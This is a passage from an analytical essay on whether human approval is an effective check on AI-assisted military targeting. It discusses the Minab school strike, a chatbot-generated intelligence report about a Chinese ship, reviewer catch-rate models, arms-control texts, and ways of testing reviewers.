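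Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions have already caught some anomalies. Staff will now have better reason to expect a warning, but unless they know how many stale records the functions miss, they could again be too confident that one will come.

#### How much the hurry mattered

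The officials partly blamed time pressure. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Of the three limits, tempo was the main one here, because the school was not moving and no image of it was brief.

They also described causes that had little to do with speed. The Pentagon had cut its units for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those units reviewed the site before the strike, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error. The Decoder reports that it is not known whether anyone started another optional process, for vetting targets, though a former senior intelligence official thought skipping it on the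 first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The record had been wrong since at least 2018, so a deadline in February 2026 could at most explain why nobody corrected it that month. With another week, planners might have ordered a new image and seen the playground, or they might have used the time to add targets.

#### The state of the investigation

By early March, a preliminary review had concluded that the United States was probably responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. The full investigation began that month. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that on 13 July members of Congress called for its findings to be published. The Jerusalem Post, relaying CNN, reports in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that investigators had by then interviewed service members involved in the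 strike, and that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon described the incident as still under investigation. The same month, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and reported that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The most recent account, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), states that the reasons for the strike had not been given as of 22 November. It is a Russian regional site's summary of reporting that includes an article in The Atlantic.

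The claims about reliance on Maven come from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. They are plausible and fairly specific, but some of the officials may have an interest in whether the public blames the software, the staff cuts or the order to hurry.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report falsely stated that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they add little independent confirmation because nearly all of them depend on the same four people.

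Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with public information and classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

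The report's format may have done as much harm as the original mistake. Officers might have questioned an answer they knew came from a chatbot, but they received what looked like an ordinary report from a colleague. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, makes a similar point about the familiar layout. Commanders could not adjust for a machine's error rate without knowing that a machine was involved.

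Aircraft were already in the air and armed U.S. personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship when officials decided to look more closely at the intelligence behind the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They found that a chatbot had helped produce the intelligence report and had misidentified the ship's cargo, and they called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, and CNN could not establish what it was carrying.

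Ynetnews describes who found the error and roughly when, so Keating's statement that CNN's report doesn't reveal how it was discovered is too strong. What prompted the closer look is unknown. The procedure worked, though late, if a required review before boarding caught the mistake, but the next false report might get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to be curious. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force.

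This case clearly meets the first three tests. The chatbot was wrong, the analyst and then the commanders relied on it, and a check was possible, since officials eventually made one. Keating calls the case apparently a textbook example of automation bias, which fits the analyst reasonably well. But the commanders' mistake was to trust a human report, as the captain of the Vincennes did.

There is no direct evidence for the fourth test. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it, but they were not talking about this case. A ship takes hours or days to reach its destination, so there may have been plenty of time to read the manifest.

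The case involved only text, so it provides little evidence about how people identify what they see. It is relevant to the steps after identification, when people may no longer be able to tell where a wrong answer came from. One of CNN's sources said the case was not isolated but did not say how many others there were.

### Operator workload in Ukraine

Evidence from Ukraine shows a high tempo over a long period, but includes no documented case to which the four tests apply. Ukraine's Avengers system analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People validate the targets and decide which ones to use scarce munitions on.

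That maximum works out to one detection every 50 seconds, day and night, but the article doesn't give the number of reviewers who share the work. It also doesn't give the number of repeat detections of the same vehicle, which reviewers could clear quickly.

It does give reasons to think that staff are scarce. Front-line units operate at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Losses like these leave fewer and less experienced people to do the same work. But drone operators near the front may not be the people who check Avengers' detections, so the two sets of figures can't simply be combined.

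The article warns that exhausted analysts may come to approve recommendations they cannot properly assess. This inference is reasonable given the workload and fits the deadline experiments, in which hurried people checked less. However, the article cites no measurement of Ukrainian reviewers' accuracy, and its example of rubber-stamping is from Gaza. Overloaded reviewers could also make the opposite error and ignore most detections, which would protect bystanders from false labels but leave real targets untouched.

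For some tasks, Ukraine has removed the requirement for a person to approve each attack. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without individual approval, because waiting for it during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. No operator can therefore over-trust the system during a single interception. Commanders judge how far to trust it beforehand, when they decide where and when to switch it on.

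### Why field data are thin

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. The public learned more about the Vincennes within two months than it learned about Minab in nearly nine, because the Navy released most of Fogarty's report. A War on the Rocks article cites the review of a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. The review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The article argues that nobody could do the same for a system if nobody can trace how it reached a recommendation. The Minab inquiry has apparently traced the faulty record, so the problem there is mainly that the findings have not been published. It would be harder to reconstruct why a language model reached a conclusion about a ship's cargo.

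Even if militaries disclosed every failed strike, the record would leave out the errors that people caught. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of which are wrong, and reviewers reject 45 of the wrong ones. Five strikes then hit the wrong place. If only five of the 1,000 were wrong and reviewers rejected none of them, five strikes would still hit the wrong place. An outsider would see the same record of failed strikes in both cases, although reviewers caught 90% of the errors in the first and none in the second.

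Near misses could distinguish the two, but no armed force publishes a count of them. A few become public by chance. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. The incident with the Chinese ship became public months later, through anonymous sources. Routine corrections, such as an analyst deleting a wrong "enemy" label, go unreported. The public cases are therefore mostly disasters and narrow escapes, and they can't show how often people defer to a machine.

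Targeting software could record when a label appeared, which images the reviewer opened, and when she approved or rejected the target. If armed forces keep such records, they have not released them, so the debate over review time relies on one officer's estimate of 20 seconds and on averages calculated by dividing the length of a day by the number of strikes.

Even with a log of viewing times, researchers would need to know what each target really was to tell whether reviewers missed errors. A reviewer who approves a target in three seconds may be careless, or may be looking for the fourth time at a tank they have followed since dawn. After many strikes, nobody visits the site to find out who was there. If a force counts the dead as fighters because its software listed them as fighters, its records will show neither the software's error nor the reviewer's failure to catch it.

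## Whether human approval is an effective safeguard

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make, Oliverio reports. American commanders take the opposite view when they point out that a person makes every final decision. Their reassurance depends on four premises:

1. The reviewer has information that doesn't come from the machine.
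2. The reviewer has time to use it.
3. The reviewer acts on a doubt instead of setting it aside.
4. The reviewer can stop the strike, in practice as well as on paper.

Leaving luck aside, a reviewer catches an error only if all four hold. Write $I$, $T$, $D$ and $S$ for information, time, acting on doubt and stopping the strike. The *catch rate*, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer stops, is then

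$$P(\text{catch}) = P(I)\,P(T \mid I)\,P(D \mid I,T)\,P(S \mid I,T,D).$$

If each of the four factors is 80%, the catch rate is $0.8^4$, or 41%. Each part would look fairly sound to an inspector, yet most errors would get through. Perfecting one part would raise the catch rate only to 51%.

### A review of 1,000 nominations

If software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors, 60 wrong strikes go ahead. Whether the reviewer did well depends on how many valid targets she also rejected.

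| What the reviewer does | Wrong targets struck | Valid targets struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejects 40% of wrong targets and no valid ones | 60 | 900 | 6.3% |
| Rejects 40% of wrong targets and 10% of valid ones | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| Rejects 40% of all targets at random | 60 | 540 | 10% |

The reviewer in the bottom row rejects targets at random, without looking at an image, and still catches 40% of the errors. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of wrong rejections. If "reject" counts as the response, a reviewer who rejects 40% of wrong targets and 10% of valid ones has a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.0, compared with zero for the random reviewer, who rejects valid and wrong targets at the same rate.

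When a reviewer rejects valid targets, the fighters she spares may kill soldiers or civilians. Her rejections can also lead to more wrong strikes if the commander seeks extra nominations to replace the rejected targets. Suppose the commander wants 900 valid strikes, but she passes only 810 valid targets per 1,000 nominations. The commander then needs about 1,111 nominations. About 111 of those are wrong, and she approves 67 of them, seven more than she would approve among 1,000 nominations.

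To weigh the two kinds of mistake, let $e$ be the share of nominations that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $r$ the share of valid targets that the reviewer rejects. Let $w$ be how many times worse a wrong strike is than the loss of a valid target. Review does more good than harm if

$$w\,e\,c > (1-e)\,r.$$

With $c$ at 40% and $r$ at 10%, $w$ must exceed 2.25. Anyone who gives civilian deaths much weight would set $w$ well above that. But if the software improved so that only 1% of its nominations were wrong, $w$ would have to exceed about 25 to justify the same reviewer's rejections.

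### Information that the machine lacks

A reviewer who sees only a label and the software's confidence score cannot tell a wrong label from a right one with the same score. She could reject every nomination scored below 80%, but the software could do that without her. To catch a misidentification, she needs other evidence, such as the image itself, a newer image or an intercepted call.

A human reviewer may not have the independent information needed to catch an error. The commanders who nearly boarded a Chinese ship had received a chatbot's claim formatted like a colleague's report. A reviewer who checked the Minab school against the main targeting database would have found the same false record that Maven had received. More reviewers wouldn't have helped if they all consulted that database, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

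One reply is that the person approving a target doesn't need a separate source, because people and software misidentify different pictures. Soldiers did far better than an early version of Maven at recognising tanks, especially in snow. Software might mistake a farm trailer for a rocket launcher because of its outline, while a person might notice the hay. This is a good reply when the picture is clear and stays on the screen. It doesn't cover false records, and it is weaker for analysts who have learned to make the software's mistakes after using it for a long time.

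Another reply is that people know things that have nothing to do with recognising targets. War on the Rocks explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander in a crowded district has been correctly identified and is lawful to attack, but he is in secret ceasefire talks that took months to arrange. He is also about to move to an unknown location. Software that recognised his face would have no information about the talks. Someone who knew about them could have a good reason to stop the strike, even if she could never have spotted a mistaken identity.

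Human approval could therefore be a useful check on whether to attack, but a poor one on who or what the target is. According to the same article, even the check on whether to attack may be limited, because software can determine which options a commander sees. For example, if the software nominates five targets and omits a sixth, a commander can choose carefully among the five without ever considering the sixth.

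The article proposes using AI as a "live red team" to test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. A program wouldn't get tired, but it would need independent information as much as a person does. A program that read only the targeting database would have confirmed the school as a military site. One that compared the date of each record with the newest satellite picture would have been more likely to catch the error.

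### Time and the number of reviewers

One person spending 20 seconds on each nomination could review 1,000 in 5.6 hours, within a single shift. At 10 minutes each, the same review would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each.

That is about the size of the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, although its members also have other work. War on the Rocks argues that no armed force can keep its present model of oversight at 1,000 strikes a day. But reviewers can check different targets at the same time, so when targets can wait, reviews are short largely because of how many reviewers a force chooses to assign.

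Hiring more reviewers reduces the number of targets each person must review when they arrive quickly, but it doesn't give anyone more time when a response is due soon or the target is visible only briefly. If a launcher will drive off in ten seconds, each reviewer still has only ten seconds to decide.

Longer reviews might also stop too few wrong strikes to justify the extra time. Suppose that 10-minute reviews caught 70% of the errors and 20-second reviews caught 40%. The longer reviews would take 161 more hours and stop 30 more wrong strikes. That is about 5.4 hours of work for each, which is little by the standards of a military campaign. But the 70% is made up, and the drone-strike experiments give reason not to assume it. Participants had unlimited time and, in the laboratory, still gave up about half of the correct answers that the robot contradicted. Ten minutes would help reviewers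 little if they had no evidence to check.

A force could compromise by screening every target quickly and then rechecking some of them. Rechecking the reviewer's 130 rejections, of which 40 were wrong targets and 90 were valid, would take another 22 hours and could restore many of the valid targets, but it would find none of the 60 wrong targets she approved. Rechecking a random tenth of the approved targets for 10 minutes each would take about 15 hours and cover roughly six of those 60. Choosing approved targets close to homes and schools would probably prevent more deaths for the same effort, provided the force's maps show those buildings accurately.

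### From doubt to refusal

Many participants in the drone-strike experiments followed the robot while still unsure that it was right. Enemark suggests this could happen in combat because people confused by fast, complicated events may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine. He calls such trust forced and therefore false. Information overload can have a similar effect, because handing part of the judgement to the software makes the work more bearable.

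A reviewer in this state doesn't believe that the machine is especially accurate, so showing her its error rate might not change what she does. She needs an alternative to approving the target. A "not sure" button that sends the target to a colleague would at least make it easier to act on doubt, provided the colleague has more than twenty seconds to decide.

The reviewer's incentives may also favour approval. If she rejects a real launcher and it fires that night, her superiors will know she rejected it. If she approves a strike on a farmhouse, she shares the blame with the analyst, the commander and the software, and quite possibly nobody will find out who lived there. According to War on the Rocks, commanders can be expected to want strong checks because a bad strike could end their careers or even put them in prison. That would be true if investigators usually established what had gone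 wrong and published it, but the record of recent wars gives little reason to expect this.

There is also evidence that people act on their doubts. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were averse to AI recommendations, most of all when a strike threatened many bystanders. When an AI wrongly contradicted West Point cadets' correct answers, the cadets kept about nine in ten of those answers, by the estimate given earlier. They had worked out their own answers before seeing the advice, and most were good at the task. Doubt probably leads to refusal more often when people have had the chance to work out an answer first, so the third premise is least likely to hold where the first two have already failed.

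### Authority to stop a strike

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship when aircraft were already in the air, so people in the chain of command can stop an operation even at a late stage. The specialists most likely to object to the attack at Minab had no part in planning it and nobody consulted them, so their authority made little difference.

The effect of a reviewer's authority also depends on what happens if she doesn't answer in time. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes a future move from current systems, in which a person initiates an action, towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

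In the current arrangement, silence means no strike. With monitoring alone, silence could mean that the strike goes ahead. Suppose that the reviewer of 1,000 nominations gets through only half of them before the deadline, at her usual standard:

| Rule | Wrong targets struck | Valid targets struck |
|---|---|---|
| Strike only if she approves | 30 | 405 |
| Strike unless she objects | 80 | 855 |

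She does the same work under both rules. If strikes go ahead unless she objects, her catch rate falls to 20%, or 20 of the 100 errors. If strikes need her approval, the targets she has no time to review are not struck, which spares 50 more wrong targets but also 450 valid ones. A commander under missile attack could reasonably accept the monitoring rule for interceptors, as Ukraine has done by not requiring individual approval. The rule would be much harder to justify for a building that could be struck a day later.

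The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the two statements are compatible.

### A good machine with a hurried reviewer

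Someone could accept all of these objections and still argue that civilians are safer with the software. The fair comparison is with a person working alone, who also makes mistakes. In a hypothetical group of 500 enemy and 500 civilian vehicles, the unaided analyst from the earlier example strikes 84% of the enemy vehicles and 31% of the civilian ones. In the assisted case, the software nominates 95% of the enemy vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones, and a hurried reviewer rejects 10% of the valid nominations and 40% of the wrong ones.

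| | Enemy vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 420 | 155 |
| Software alone | 475 | 25 |
| Software and hurried reviewer | 428 | 15 |

Even with a mediocre reviewer, the pair strikes about as many enemies as the analyst alone and a tenth as many civilian vehicles. Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment gives the idea some support, since a good system's advice made participants more accurate. Russia made a related argument about autonomous weapons at a meeting in Geneva in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that such weapons have big advantages and can do less harm, but he gave no figures.

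The conclusion holds even if the assumed accuracy is quite far off. With this reviewer, the pair would strike more civilian vehicles than the analyst alone only if the software nominated more than half of them. The conclusion depends more on which analyst the pair is compared with. An analyst who mistakes 31% of civilian vehicles for enemies is working from poor images or in a hurry. One with clear images and a second source might strike only 2%, or ten vehicles, and do better than the pair.

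The number of strikes also matters. If the software lets the force examine ten times as many vehicles, the pair will strike 150 civilian ones, nearly as many as the analyst did alone. Almost as many civilians will then die, even though each strike is more likely to be justified. Accuracy figures do not measure whether the extra attacks shorten the war and so save lives later.

The example also does little to justify hurrying the reviewer. Of the 140 civilian vehicles spared, the software accounts for 130 and the reviewer for ten. An armed force could keep the software and give the reviewer more time, which might spare some of the remaining 15 civilian vehicles.

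### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. Enemark quotes its central requirement, that a weapon's design must leave the people in charge of it "appropriate levels of human judgment". He takes "appropriate" to mean that not just any human involvement is enough. The directive also requires that operators who supervise an autonomous weapon be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

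The word still leaves open how much is necessary. The directive also governs weapon systems, and a program that recommends targets to a person is not obviously one. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The 2023 wording may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. The revised targeting doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but NDTV notes that it doesn't provide them. The doctrine also tells the armed forces to avoid relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary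 of the same reporting.

The United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. Endorsing states agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand what it can do and judge when to use it. The November 2023 version adds that this training should reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but don't establish one.

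#### The United Nations text

Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a request that states "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also includes recommendations for realistic simulations, training and understandable interfaces, and a proposal to limit how many attacks a system can carry out autonomously, which would limit tempo.

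The draft applies only to weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. If a person approves each strike, the system falls outside that definition. The clause on automation bias would then not cover an analyst who repeatedly clicks "accept", even though this is the kind of person at risk of it. A lawyer might argue that a two-second click does not count as intervention, but the draft contains no test for deciding whether it does.

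The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that the law requires human control and judgement. It also reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This loss matters for human approval because a reviewer can hardly decide how far to trust a system without knowing how reliable it is. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the automation-bias clause among the cuts, but the clause may still have been removed.

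The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Even a binding treaty would not cover systems like Maven if it kept the draft's definition.

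#### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make it possible for the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of it. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier object that this focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

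None of these texts sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a force could comply with all of them even if its reviewers caught only 10% of errors.

### Making people think before they approve

*Cognitive forcing* is a term from medicine for a prompt that interrupts a quick diagnosis and makes the doctor think again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. Others had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explaining its answer did.

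People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs were also less helpful to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Analysts who disliked having to enter a first answer might look for ways around it, such as entering the same one every time.

Later experiments suggest another drawback. In Kokje's face-matching study, limiting when people saw the advice also made them disregard more of it when it was correct. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help, and those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

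A reviewer who rejects more nominations, good and bad alike, has become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. Making her answer before she sees the system's answer raises the share of wrong nominations she catches from 40% to 60%, and the share of valid ones she rejects from 10% to 20%. She would stop 20 more wrong strikes but lose 90 more valid targets. Her sensitivity (d′), which measures how well she distinguishes valid nominations from wrong ones, would hardly change, rising from about 1.0 to 1.1. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is considered at least 4.5 times as bad as losing a valid target. A force could get much the same result by telling her to reject more nominations.

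If the first answer takes another 20 seconds, the time for 1,000 nominations doubles to 11.1 hours. That is practical for a list of buildings, but not for an analyst who has ten seconds in total. Advice on request could take less time, because she would ask for it only for difficult images. The saving depends on her knowing which images are difficult.

#### When agreeing increases trust

Many approval systems show the reviewer the machine's label and ask them to agree or disagree, instead of asking for an independent answer. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, tested how being asked to agree or disagree affects people's trust. Of their 192 participants, 43 were students at a graduate school for military officers, and the rest came from an online labour market.

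Each participant played an imagery analyst and judged 21 pictures that an AI had marked up. The pictures were ambiguous, or the markings hid some of the detail. Half of the conditions required participants to agree or disagree with the AI, and the other half required them only to acknowledge its advice. After a fixed time of 5 to 35 seconds, everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to delegate the decision to the AI. Delegating meant the AI would catalogue such an image for faster processing in future.

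The AI was right on 48% of the pictures, though nobody told the participants this. Participants who had agreed or disagreed with its advice were consistently more willing to delegate to it than those who had only acknowledged the advice.

Humr and Canan measured the effect by comparing the two groups. They counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate. If being asked made no difference, the share of the unasked group who delegated should equal

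$$P(\text{agree})\,P(\text{delegate} \mid \text{agree}) + P(\text{disagree})\,P(\text{delegate} \mid \text{disagree}),$$

with each probability taken from the group that was asked. It usually didn't, and the largest gaps came at 5 and 25 seconds. The researchers model the gap with the mathematics of quantum probability. A simpler reading is that the question changed people's minds, perhaps because someone who has just endorsed a machine's answer wants to be consistent.

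If that happens in targeting, each approval could make the reviewer slightly more willing to rely on the AI next time. The experiment doesn't show this, because it measured willingness to delegate rather than whether people caught errors, and participants never found out how accurate the AI was. Its results do suggest that recording whether a reviewer agrees with a label is a different safeguard from recording what she thought before she saw it, and that recording agreement may be harmful.

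### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airports find out what their screeners miss by using software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage. The software tells the screener about the planted image after she responds. A targeting force could test the people who approve targets in the same way, by mixing in nominations that it knows to be wrong.

Planting 50 errors among 1,000 nominations would add 17 minutes of review time at 20 seconds per nomination, or 8.3 hours at 10 minutes per nomination. If a reviewer caught 20 of the 50, her estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish her from a colleague who caught 50%, but results pooled over several weeks or a whole team could be quite precise. The force would also have to mix in nominations it knows are valid, because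 otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. A bus labelled as a tank would test only whether the reviewer is paying attention. A hay trailer labelled as a rocket launcher would test whether she can correct a typical software mistake, and an old record of a depot that is now a clinic would test whether she looks for a newer picture. However, a force can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. To plant a case like the Minab school, it would first have had to realise that the database could be years out of date.

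Planting errors also changes how reviewers behave, because people report something more readily when it is more common. If 1% of the software's nominations are wrong, adding 50 errors to 1,000 nominations raises the share of wrong ones to nearly 6%. The reviewer would probably reject a larger share of the wrong ones than she would in an ordinary week, so an occasional test would overstate how well she usually catches errors. In a permanent programme, her extra alertness would be part of the safeguard, and she would also get prompt feedback, which analysts otherwise seldom have.

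Testing reviewers with planted targets carries two dangers. A planted target could be passed to a weapon, so the software would have to withdraw it as soon as the reviewer answered. A reviewer who knows about the tests might also mistake a strange but real target nomination for a test and treat it less seriously.

Planted errors could also show which of the four premises fails. A force could give some reviewers more time, give others a newer image, and let all of them note any doubts privately before they answer. If reviewers noted doubts on 70% of the planted errors but rejected only 40%, finding out why they approved targets they doubted would matter more than giving them longer reviews.
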